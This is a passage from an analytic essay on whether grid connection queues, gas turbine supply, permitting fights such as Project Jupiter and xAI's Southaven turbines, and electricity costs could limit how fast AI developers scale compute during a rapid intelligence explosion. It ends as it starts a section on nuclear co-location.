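PJM's plan is the most ambitious on speed. It would study new power plants and loads of 50 MW or more together in a 12-month process, which PJM says should be twice as fast as its present one. But PJM does not expect to open the first application window until late November 2027. A developer that applied then would get its results around the end of 2028 and then still have to wait for construction. Even if FERC approves the whole plan, it would come too late for an intelligence explosion that began in 2027.

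### Local opposition and Goldman's warning

The Texas pause was unusually broad, but other places have also stopped approving data centres. Jacobs mentions a statewide moratorium in New York. Mills reports that Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects, in the United States and elsewhere, that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. Residents object to noise, water use, pollution and higher electricity bills. Faster engineering studies would do little to advance a project that the county opposes.

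In October 2026, Goldman warned that energy bottlenecks could stall the AI race, citing these cancellations, the five-year median wait for power plants and a queue of about 2,600 GW. The queue figure appears to be out of date, since it matches the peak Berkeley Lab recorded at the end of 2023, and the backlog has since fallen by at least a fifth. A queue of proposed power plants is also an odd measure of shortage, because it shows how much supply developers would like to build, most of which they will abandon.

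Goldman expects data centres' power demand worldwide to grow 170% between 2025 and 2030, or about 22% a year, with more than 60% of that growth in the United States. A developer that wanted ten times its compute within two years would need its power supply to grow by about 126% a year, even with more efficient chips. That would be much harder for a grid that already struggles to meet ordinary growth, at least if several developers tried it at once.

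### Flexible load

The main counterargument is that the grid has plenty of spare capacity most of the time. Utilities build it for the few hours a year when demand peaks, usually on very hot or very cold days. If a data centre's operator agrees to draw less power from the grid in those hours, making the data centre a "flexible load", the utility can connect it before finishing the upgrades needed only for those hours.

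In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load each of 22 regions, which together cover about 95% of American peak demand, could take. They used several years of hourly demand data and assumed that each region could serve as much demand as it had at its past seasonal peaks. They then added a constant new load to every hour and raised it until the amount over that limit reached a chosen share of the new load's yearly energy use.

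| Share of yearly energy the new load gives up | Equivalent at full load | New load the grid could serve | Average length of each cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 hours a year | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 44 hours a year | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 88 hours a year | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

The second column expresses the cuts as the equivalent hours of complete shutdown. Most cuts would be partial, so they would affect more hours than the column shows, but in nearly 90% of the affected hours the data centres could keep at least half their power.

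Even the lowest figure is more than the 50 GW that Anthropic expects American AI to need in 2028. But the study covers only whether a region has enough power in total, not whether the lines to a particular site could carry it. A site at the end of a full line would still have to wait. Electric vehicles, factories and heating will also use some of the same spare capacity. Gramlich attributes about half of the current growth in American demand to uses other than data centres.

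A company would lose 22 hours of computing from a year of power cuts at the 0.25% level, and 24 hours from a single day's delay in opening the site. For a company waiting for power, accepting the cuts would therefore be worthwhile if it brought the connection forward by even a week. The usual objection is that AI chips are too expensive to leave idle, but their expense is also a reason to avoid delay.

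The objection is stronger for companies that sell a service, since their customers may need answers when the grid is under strain. These companies can keep their chips running on batteries or backup generators. Works in Progress cites a cost of $1,300 per kilowatt for batteries that last four hours, longer than the average cut in the table. At that price, batteries for the whole 1.2 GW Abilene campus would cost about $1.6 billion, or less than 4% of a project expected to cost well over $40 billion. However, a long heat wave or winter storm could outlast the batteries, and cuts may not stay near the average as more flexible loads join the grid.

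Research is easier to interrupt than serving customers. A company can save the state of a training run, stop it for two hours and resume, and AI researchers lose only time by waiting. That time would be very valuable during an intelligence explosion, but so would getting another gigawatt a year earlier.

Grid operators and regulators began to put this into practice in 2026. In May, Texas approved a 760 MW campus beside an existing gas plant on condition that it cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT, McEntush reports. In June, FERC allowed the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, to offer large loads a conditional service, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). PJM's November proposal also includes a service that it could interrupt. None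 of these arrangements has run long enough to show how often operators will cut the power or how many years the arrangements save.

### What a developer could get in two years

A data centre that can cut its power use when the grid is strained has a shorter wait for network upgrades and new power plants, but it still needs a connection study, a substation and transformers. How much these delay the connection depends on when the developer started on them.

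A developer with 2 GW that wanted ten times the compute in two years would need about 8 GW more, which is over a quarter of the data centre growth that PJM expects across its region between 2024 and 2030. If it applied only when the explosion began, it would probably get little of this from the grid in time. It might find a few sites that already have spare capacity and a substation, such as closed factories, but enough sites to supply 8 GW would be hard to find.

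A developer that applied for a connection years earlier would be in a much stronger position. The large AI sites that the IEA tracks should have about three times their September 2026 capacity once complete. Some make their own power and rivals own many of them, but their developers have already been through much of the process. An explosion that began in 2027 could use the connections that companies applied for in 2024 and 2025. Premise 3 is therefore strong for power that a developer requests after a fast explosion has begun, but much weaker for capacity already on the way.

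## Electricity's small share of the cost of AI computing

A developer that cannot get enough grid power in time can generate its own, build in another country, or buy out someone who already has a connection. Premise 4 is that off-grid power and other locations cannot fill the gap in time. These alternatives usually cost more than ordinary grid power, so they help only if an AI company can afford them.

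### What a gigawatt of computing costs

In May 2026 Epoch AI modelled a typical American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, owned and run by a large cloud company. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its cost at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spreading the upfront cost over the life of the equipment and buildings and including the return investors expect brings the total to $8.5 billion a year. Servers make up 60% of that annual total.

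Epoch AI assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, and that cooling and other building systems add 14% to that. Under these assumptions, the site uses about 7.1 TWh a year, which costs $0.59 billion, or 7% of the total cost. The other 93% covers servers, networking, buildings, substations, land, maintenance, site staff, water and taxes. The total excludes the salaries of AI researchers.

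Electricity's share of the yearly cost depends on how long the owner keeps the chips. If the owner replaces them after three years, the total yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and electricity's share falls below 5%. If the owner keeps them for seven years, the total is about $7 billion and the share is about 8%.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) compare electricity costs with revenue instead. They find that electricity generally costs less than 10% of an American AI data centre's annual revenue, and less than 5% in their main scenario. The investment firm Bernstein estimates a higher electricity bill, about $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. But that estimate assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly twice Epoch AI's, and a site that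 runs at full load all year.

Electricity matters much more to companies that don't pay for the chips. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers*, which covers landlords whose tenants bring their own servers, attributes the cost differences between countries to electricity prices and cooling needs. Once chips are included, cheap electricity is a much smaller advantage. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* concludes that the United States can build far more cost-efficient data centres than China, despite China's cheaper power.

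A training run uses the same kind of chips and buildings for a few months, so electricity should be a similar share of its computing cost. Running the 150 MW site that trained Grok 3 at full power for 120 days would use about 430 GWh of electricity, which would cost $35 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. Research budgets also include staff, so if compute is two thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, electricity is about 5% of the total.

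### Paying two or four times as much

At $80 per megawatt-hour, the 8.76 TWh that a site drawing 1 GW uses in a year costs $0.70 billion.

Epoch AI's $8.5 billion is for a gigawatt of computing equipment, which needs 1.14 GW from the grid at full load. Costs other than electricity are therefore about $6.9 billion a year per gigawatt of grid power. Cost estimates can differ widely depending on which kind of gigawatt they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

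| Electricity price per MWh | Yearly electricity bill | Total yearly cost | Electricity's share | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0.70 billion | $7.6 billion | 9% | – |
| $160 | $1.40 billion | $8.3 billion | 17% | 9% |
| $320 | $2.80 billion | $9.7 billion | 29% | 28% |

Electricity's share at $80 per megawatt-hour is 9% rather than 7% because the table assumes full load all year. For each megawatt-hour it uses, the company spends $80 on electricity and about $790 on chips, buildings and staff. Even at four times the normal electricity price, those other costs make up more than 70% of the total, and most of them continue without power.

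### The cost of opening late

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, a 1 GW site would earn nearly $2 billion a month, and about 11 days of revenue would pay for a year's electricity. If the site opened three months late, it would miss up to $6 billion in revenue, enough to pay for more than eight years of electricity.

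Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that their revenue estimates are much less certain than their cost estimates. But even if customers paid only enough to cover the $7.6 billion yearly cost in the table, three months of revenue would be $1.9 billion, enough to pay for more than two and a half years of electricity.

Lost revenue also overstates the damage, because the site can earn some of the money later and the company can often postpone buying the chips. To allow for this, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site is worth about $10 billion over its life and calculate how much each problem reduces that value.

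| Problem | Loss of value, 100 MW site |
|---|---|
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price for the life of the site | $441 million |

A company would therefore do better to pay double for electricity permanently than to wait a year for it at the normal price. If it paid the higher price only for the year it gained, it could afford much more than double. At $320 per megawatt-hour instead of $80, a year's power for 100 MW would cost an extra $210 million, less than half the cost of waiting. One Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that if you have power for a GPU, "you're going to get demand, whatever the power costs."

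These figures are for an owner that sells computing at market prices. A laboratory would presumably pay more if it believed it was in an intelligence explosion and expected another gigawatt to speed up its own research.

### The case that developers can buy their way out

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), an essay by Ho and three colleagues, argues that power will not seriously hold back American AI. Chips cost roughly ten times as much as the power to run them, so companies willing to buy the chips will also pay a premium for power.

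The essay starts from an aggressive forecast that American AI will need 100 GW by 2030. That is about 10% of the country's peak power capacity and would require growth of 2–3% a year, which the United States has not seen since the 1980s. Ho and his colleagues argue that Americans have hardly tried to build faster, because demand was flat. Real electricity prices barely changed over about twenty years, and they would have risen if the country had wanted more power but been unable to build it.

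They add up the possible sources. Gas turbines could cover a large part of the demand. Solar installations at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW in five years, which they cut to 40 GW because panels produce nothing at night and much less than their maximum on average. Flexible load could free another 76 GW or more, though they worry that nobody has tried it on such a scale. AI companies could also buy equipment that others have ordered. The turbine maker GE Vernova says only a small portion of its orders, which stretch into 2028, relate to data centres.

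Epoch AI concludes that power bottlenecks will probably add "months — but not years" to construction times. On this view, companies complain about power because the fast options are expensive and unfamiliar, and because they want cheaper electricity.

So far OpenAI's Abilene campus fits that prediction. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the campus to pass 1 GW in July 2026. Its last two buildings came online around 1 November 2026, so it was probably about four months late. The delay may have had nothing to do with power, and one campus is a small sample.

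NYU Development Research Institute's *Power Is the First AI Policy* is more pessimistic, reporting that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data centres planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellations, mainly for lack of electrical equipment. That figure combines delays of any length with cancellations, so it does not show whether the typical delay is months or years.

Even if Epoch AI is right, a delay of six months would take up half of a one-year intelligence explosion.

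### A cheap input can still be scarce

Because electricity is a small share of the cost of AI computing, a higher price would do little harm to a developer, but this doesn't determine how much more electricity the higher price would produce. A company can't make up for missing power by hiring more people or buying more chips of the same kind. If a data centre loses a tenth of its power, it loses almost a tenth of its computing, even though the lost power was less than 1% of its costs. More efficient chips can partly substitute for power, but efficiency improves too slowly to replace much of it within a year.

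Economists measure the response of supply to price by its elasticity, ε, which is the percentage increase in the quantity supplied when the price rises by 1%. If ε is constant, then

change in quantity = (change in price)^ε

where both changes are multiples of the starting value. Suppose AI needs 10% more electricity than the country now produces, and nobody else cuts back. With an elasticity of 1, the price has to rise by 10%. With an elasticity of 0.1 it has to rise 2.6-fold, and with 0.05 it has to rise 6.7-fold. These elasticities are only illustrations, but the supply of electricity is certainly much less elastic over months than over a decade.

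Until new plants and lines can be finished, a higher electricity price can lead owners to run existing plants for more hours or keep old ones open. Once every plant is running at full output, raising the price further can't increase supply until someone builds more capacity. In the long run, high prices pay for new plants and for more factories to make turbines and transformers. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* contrasts the year it can take to build a data centre with the decade that new energy infrastructure may take.

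PJM ran into this short-run limit in 2025, when it could not buy enough capacity even though the cost of its auctions had risen sharply. Supply has responded faster in Texas. According to *AI is not hiking your electricity bill*, the state added huge amounts of solar, wind and battery storage as demand grew, and household prices rose only modestly after inflation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, connects new power projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere, because it lets them start before all the grid upgrades are complete. So how fast supply responds depends partly on rules that a government can change.

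A single developer can get power much sooner than the whole industry can, because it can outbid current users. If a factory closes and a data centre takes over its site and grid connection, nobody has to build a new power plant. But most factories draw little power compared with what a developer might want. Works in Progress reports that the first phase of TSMC's chip plant in Arizona will draw 200 MW and that the biggest American battery factories draw 115 MW. A developer that wanted another 8 GW would have to replace about 40 such chip plants or 70 such battery factories, and closing chip plants would reduce the supply of chips that data centres need.

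Outbidding also does nothing for the industry's total if the loser is another AI company, though it could still help a single leading developer.

### Connections, household bills and politics

Utilities usually can't sell a developer a place at the front of the connection queue, however much it offers for electricity. They are regulated monopolies, and the Energy Department's request for "non-discriminatory" connections would make it harder for them to favour the richest applicant. A developer can still use money indirectly, for instance by paying for a substation or buying a project that already has a connection agreement.

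Other customers may also have to pay the higher price. If electricity became 6.7 times as expensive, the yearly cost of AI computing in the example above would rise by about half, but few households or factories could afford electricity at that price.

The evidence that data centres have raised household bills so far is less clear than the political argument suggests. *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, describes sharp price increases in California, Maine and Maryland, while prices in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada fell in real terms between 2019 and 2025. Ostrovsky cites a Berkeley Lab study in which states where demand grew faster tended to have lower average prices. A utility with spare capacity can spread the cost of its existing lines over more sales. But data centre companies also look for places with cheap,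 plentiful power, which could explain some of the pattern.

The effect is probably larger where spare capacity has run out. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Ostrovsky reports that an independent monitor estimated that data centres contributed up to a quarter of the increase. TrendForce describes an Ohio brickmaker whose monthly capacity charge, its share of the cost of keeping enough power plants available, rose from about $1,600 to $12,000. TrendForce also names gas prices, extreme weather and ageing equipment as causes of higher bills.

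AI companies could afford to protect other customers from higher bills. In March 2026 the White House introduced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge to encourage technology companies to pay for the new power infrastructure they need. Doubling the price of electricity adds only 9% to the cost of computing, so this is a small expense for a company that would otherwise have to wait for power. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) opposes restrictions that single out data centres and favours making grid connections easier for every kind of project.

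The public may still object even if developers pay for their electricity. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, the former congressman Brad Carson describes the difficulty of asking Americans to spend perhaps a trillion dollars on the grid for a technology whose makers say it will take their jobs. An intelligence explosion could make it harder to win their support, since jobs might start to disappear while developers were still asking for more power. The Texas pause showed that a governor can stop new connections within a day, however much the applicants would pay. A developer that generates its own electricity depends less on the connection queue and on other people's bills, but it still needs permits, equipment and fuel.

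## Gas turbines and other generation at the data centre

A data centre with its own power plant does not have to wait for a grid connection. *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's analysis for the research firm Cleanview, finds that developers plan to power more than a quarter of all proposed American data centre capacity this way, almost all of it with gas. On-site generation is therefore the most important test of premise 4, the claim that off-grid power and other locations cannot fill the gap in time.

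### Running without the grid

The public grid joins thousands of power plants, so customers rarely notice when one fails. An isolated data centre has only its own generators, so it needs spares. Suppose a site draws 1 GW and uses 34 MW turbines, each of which works 95% of the time. It needs 30 running at once. If the owner installs 33 and they fail independently, more than three will be out of action about 8% of the time, and the site will have to switch off some of its chips. With 36 turbines, the site will be short of power for about 16 hours a year. The power company NRG Energy plans a similar margin for a plant in Texas that can run with or without the grid. According to the trade magazine POWER (2026), the plant will have 1.2 GW of capacity for a 1 GW data centre.

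Sudden swings in demand are harder to handle. During a training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so a site's power draw can change sharply within a second. A large grid absorbs such swings, but a few isolated generators can't adjust that fast. Batteries make up the difference and can also power the site while a spare generator starts. S&P Global lists smoothing AI loads among the main uses of batteries at data centres.

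The plant also needs a constant supply of fuel. A plant generating 1 GW at 40% efficiency burns about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. That is far too much to bring in by truck, so a large site needs a pipeline. Many developers have chosen Texas and Pennsylvania partly because they can build close to gas fields there.

### The choice of generators

Utilities usually prefer large combined-cycle plants, in which the hot exhaust from a gas turbine boils water to drive a steam turbine. These plants get the most electricity from each unit of gas, but large turbines are very hard to obtain quickly, so data centre developers have turned to smaller machines. Some are aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines, and others are piston engines similar to those in ships. Fuel cells are another option, and make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

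| Technology | Size of one unit | Timing | Rough cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant | Hundreds of MW | Over 3 years for NRG's plant, with turbines already reserved | $70 |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 34–50 MW | 13 months from order to completion in Abilene | $55 plus installation |
| Piston engine | 0.45–5 MW | A few months if rented, often longer if new | $70 |
| Fuel cell | About 0.35 MW | About a year planned at Project Jupiter, now delayed | $27 for fuel, plus equipment |
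| Solar with batteries | Any size | Panels within months, large transformers up to 5 years or more | $145 |

These illustrative costs assume a steady 1 GW load, 20% spare capacity for the gas generators, yearly capital costs of 12% of the purchase price, and gas at $4 per million BTU. The assumed efficiencies are 55% for combined cycle, 35% for aeroderivative turbines, 40% for engines and 50% for fuel cells. Equipment prices come from recent deals: $3.2 billion for NRG's 1.2 GW plant, $2,000 per kilowatt for engines, and about $1,030 per kilowatt for new aeroderivative turbines. The costs exclude maintenance, which tends to be higher for engines, so the matching $70 figures for engines and combined cycle don't mean that the two cost the same to run.

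Fuel prices could change the comparison. Analysts expect gas prices in some markets to more than triple by 2030, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is betting billions on natural gas generators*. Tripling the price would add about $70 per MWh to the cost of running engines. AI companies could still afford that, since electricity is a small part of their costs.

The solar estimate assumes 5 GW of panels at $1.20 per watt for each gigawatt of steady load, and enough batteries to last 14 hours. It does not account for a cloudy week, so the site would need more batteries or backup gas. The panels would cover at least 25,000 acres, at 5 acres per megawatt. The whole Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico, which would have 2.45 GW of fuel cells, covers 1,400 acres.

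Horton sees the wait for high-voltage transformers as an obstacle to every gigawatt-scale private network, including gas-powered ones. But xAI has installed about 1.5 GW of gas generation in two years, so the wait does not stop every large project. Generators beside the chips can use lower voltages and smaller transformers. Solar panels spread over 25,000 acres must send power much farther, so her objection is probably stronger for them.

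Few developers have tried solar on this scale. Cleanview's first survey of on-site projects, in February 2026, found that about three quarters of the equipment it could identify used gas and that almost nobody planned to build renewables in the short term (*Bypassing the Grid*).

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI showed how quickly a company could avoid the grid. In June 2024 it began bringing mobile gas generators to its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The first chips were running by early September, about four months after work on the site began. Thomas estimates that the same data centre would have come online in 2031 if xAI had built it in Virginia and waited for the grid.

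The county health department in Memphis approved permits for 15 turbines in July 2025, more than a year after the first generators arrived. For Colossus 2, xAI put a power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators wrote in July 2025 that they understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. xAI installed the first of them between August and December, without the air permits that stationary power plants need.

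On 14 April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act, arguing that xAI needed permits before it started running gas turbines at Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP counted at least 27 turbines there, with a combined capacity of 495 MW, and estimated that they could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. CNA's *NAACP sues Musk's xAI, alleging illegal operation of gas turbines* reports that Mississippi approved permits for the turbines after a public hearing in February, held with only a few days' notice.

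The federal government sided with xAI, but in October Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's motion to dismiss the case. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). She had not yet decided whether to grant the NAACP a preliminary injunction, which could restrict the turbines while the case continues.

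By mid-2026 xAI's two sites had nearly 60 turbines with a combined capacity of 1,498 MW, about three quarters of the on-site generation then running at US data centres. xAI has since installed eight converted jet engines that could together produce up to 400 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. In July its parent company, SpaceX, bought APR Energy, which owns more than 1 GW of trailer-mounted generators.

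The lawsuit has not slowed xAI so far. But much of xAI's speed came from installing generators before it had permits, and the October ruling makes that riskier for other companies. Even xAI's pace would be too slow for some kinds of intelligence explosion. To get ten times the compute in two years, a developer with 2 GW would need another 8 GW, which is over five times what xAI added in a similar period.

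### Abilene and Anthropic's generators

On-site generation has supplemented the grid at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. The developer, Crusoe, ordered ten aeroderivative turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and finished installing them in January 2026. They can produce 360 MW, a little under a third of the 1.2 GW the campus needs, so OpenAI could start large training runs before the full grid connection was ready.

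Crusoe later ordered 19 more of these turbines, for a total of 986 MW. It also agreed to pay $1.25 billion for 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. Boom expects to deliver the first in 2027. Crusoe's chief executive had told Boom's chief executive that Crusoe had "bought all the turbines we can get" and still had chips with nothing to power them.

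In late September 2026, Anthropic reportedly paid about $3.4 billion to take over commitments for 1.7 GW of gas generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas equipment supplier, along with the engineering and construction capabilities needed to install them, according to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*. The Financial Times cited a person familiar with the deal, but neither company confirmed it and Reuters could not verify it.

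NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Buys Power For AI Data Centres In $3.4 Billion Deal* reports that the generators come from Caterpillar and that Anthropic had first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR. According to Tom's Hardware, OnePWR had ordered the generators about two years earlier but needed more money to complete the orders.

If the report is right, the deal could nearly double Anthropic's power supply, which was at least 2 GW in autumn 2026. The price works out to $2,000 per kilowatt, which is very little compared with the cost of the chips the generators would power. But the deal did not increase the number of generators manufacturers will build, so it helps one developer get power sooner without making more power available to the industry.

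### Planned, under construction and running

Most of the on-site generating capacity that developers have announced has not been built yet. In June 2026 Thomas counted 59 American data centres with plans for on-site generation and checked their progress using permits, company filings and satellite images.

| Status in June 2026 | Data centres | Generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, no permit found | 33 | 53.3 GW |
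| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Running | 4 | 2.0 GW |

*Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported on 21 October that running capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. This implies that a little under 4 GW was running and about 4.4 GW was under construction. In June, Thomas had expected at most 3.2 GW to be running by the end of the year.

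Part of the increase may reflect better counting. Cleanview had started a new tracker, and Thomas mentions a large plant in Utah that began operating with almost no media attention. But some of the growth is clearly new construction. Meta hired the pipeline company Williams to build two 200 MW off-grid plants in Ohio, and Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reports that they were nearly complete after about a year.

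Other researchers give much higher figures for construction. In *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, an August 2026 analysis for the research group Global Energy Monitor, Martos counts 16.9 GW of gas plants under construction to power data centres directly, and 189 GW in all stages of development. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of construction. Thomas's figure is 7.8 GW if he includes sites where builders have started on the data centre but not on the power plant.

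The total for announced projects is the least useful figure, because developers can announce a plant before they have a customer, a permit or any equipment. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* gives the example of Fermi America, which describes its huge Texas project as under construction. The company had no tenant, so it couldn't raise the money to build, and satellite images had shown no noticeable work there for months. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) notes that even BloombergNEF's worldwide count of 181 GW, of which 165 GW is in the United States, is not a forecast of what companies will build.

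### Turbine orders and factory output

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova expects to end 2026 with at least 130 GW under contract, according to *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* (2026), a German news agency report on the company's third-quarter results. In late 2025 the company planned to raise its output to about 20 GW a year in 2026 and 24 GW in 2028. At 24 GW a year, it would take more than five years to fill those contracts.

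In 2025 Siemens Energy also planned to raise its output from about 20 GW a year to more than 30 GW by around the end of the decade, and Mitsubishi said it would double its own. Tom's Hardware puts worldwide turbine orders at more than 100 GW, compared with manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW, and the average delivery time in the US at six years.

Data centres compete with utilities worldwide for gas turbines. GE Vernova has about 100 buyers of gas equipment in 25 countries, and only 20% of them are data centre operators, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). The company expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. AI companies can pay that more easily than most utilities, so their share may grow, but only as far as other customers are willing to give up their places in the queue.

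Manufacturers have reason to be careful about building more factories, even though higher prices should encourage them to. Horton recalls that American companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005. Demand for new equipment then collapsed, and the transformer maker ABB had to close factories and lay off workers. A company that builds a turbine factory now could face the same problem if spending on AI falls.

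The supply of parts also limits turbine deliveries. Turbine blades have to survive extreme heat and stress, and Tom's Hardware reports that some take 60 to 90 weeks to make. Elon Musk has called turbine components a major constraint on deliveries, and his companies are starting to make blades themselves. That may help them in a few years, but it does little for a company that needs power within months.

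Data centres can avoid the worst of the turbine shortage by using piston engines. Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (2026) reports that planned engine capacity for data centres more than tripled in six months to 45 GW, about a quarter of all the gas capacity in development for them. But engine factories can only produce so much too. Circe Energy (2026), a Texas developer, has ordered about 2 GW of gas generation from the engine maker Cummins for delivery from 2026 to 2030.

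### How a bypass was blocked

Project Jupiter is a $165 billion campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in southern New Mexico. Its buildings are nearly complete, but it has no power. Its developers planned to generate all their own electricity, which avoided the grid queue but made the project dependent on an air permit and a gas pipeline.

Project Jupiter's developers first proposed two gas plants for the data centre. Under state rules, a plant that emits at least 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source of pollution and faces much stricter requirements. KANW's *NMED says data center Project Jupiter’s air quality applications ‘incomplete’* (2025) reports that the developers estimated emissions of 249.97 tons for one plant and 248.9 for the other. In December 2025 the state environment department ruled the applications incomplete and told the developers that a margin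 of 1.1 tons below the threshold was not practically enforceable.

In April 2026 Oracle (2026) announced that it would replace the turbines with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which it said would cut nitrogen oxides by about 92%. The change required a new permit application. Opponents challenged the permitting process in the state Supreme Court, which paused it in August and let it resume in September. The hearing officer stepped down after environmental groups accused him of bias, according to KRWG's *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026).

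New modelling then doubled the estimated pollutant concentrations. KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reports that Oracle offered in October to cut the plant's greenhouse gas emissions from 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons a year. The power developer also gave up its right to a decision by 23 November, which reduced the risk of an outright refusal, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*. The public hearing moved from September to 7 December.

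New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land and asked for a new federal environmental review, while a dozen other states urged federal regulators to approve the pipeline quickly. KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reports that during an October tour, more than 4,000 people were working at the campus, but the power plant site was empty except for a truck carrying sample equipment. The developers were also negotiating with the local utility for backup power, so they may still need the grid.

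Project Jupiter is an extreme case, but not the only one. In New Jersey, Nebius had trouble getting an air permit for a 400 MW plant that it needs to deliver most of the computing it has sold to Microsoft. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing a different state. Ohio can approve an on-site plant within 45 days without public notice or a hearing. Five states account for 83% of the capacity developers have proposed.

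Texas is the most important of them, and its rules are uncertain. Soon after the state's pause on environmental permits ended in November, regulators approved about 5 GW of on-site gas plants, including 620 engines for OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus. That brought the state's permitted total for such plants to about 26 GW, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Hinojosa, the incoming governor, says she has no power to stop data centres that already have permits.

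### How much companies could add each year

A cautious estimate counts only plants already under construction. If builders finished all of Martos's 16.9 GW, and nothing else, by the end of 2030, they would add about 4 GW a year. That is probably too low, since developers have permits and equipment for other projects they could start in 2027 or 2028.

The amount of generation that data centres can add on site each year depends mainly on how many turbines and engines factories can make. If American data centres obtained a quarter of the world's turbine output, they would get about 15 to 18 GW a year. Installing half the engines now in development for them over four years would add another 5 or 6 GW a year. The total would be more than 20 GW a year, but data centres could hardly reach this level before the end of the decade, because other customers have already reserved much of the turbine output.

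In a June analysis, Thomas estimated that 5 to 13 GW would be running by the end of 2027. Nearly 4 GW was already running in October and another 4.4 GW was under construction, so 5 GW now looks too low. A reasonable guess is that companies will add 5 to 8 GW in 2027, rising to 10 to 15 GW in 2030. That would total almost 40 GW over the four years, a little over a third of what they have announced. Higher gas prices, a fall in AI investment or a new pause in Texas could easily make the total much smaller.

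With some units kept as spares, 40 GW of generators could supply about 33 GW of data centres, slightly more than all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. That would allow substantial growth, but increasing the world's AI compute tenfold within two years would take more than 150 GW in total, even with better chips. A developer that wanted 8 GW more in 2027 and 2028 would need nearly 10 GW of generators, about two thirds of what the whole American industry might add in those two years. It could get them only by ordering well in advance or buying equipment and finished sites from rivals.

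## Data centres supplied directly by nuclear plants

A developer that cannot get enough new generators might take power from a plant already running. Nuclear plants suit data centres because they run day and night and produce a lot of power at one site. The Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania can generate 2.5 GW, more than the minimum estimate of 2 GW for Anthropic's total supply in autumn 2026.

### How co-location works

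A power plant feeds the public grid through a point of interconnection, where the plant's own equipment ends and the public network begins. FERC defines a co-located data centre as one that connects on the plant's side of that point, according to Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026). The data centre takes the power it needs, and the rest of the plant's output flows to the grid.

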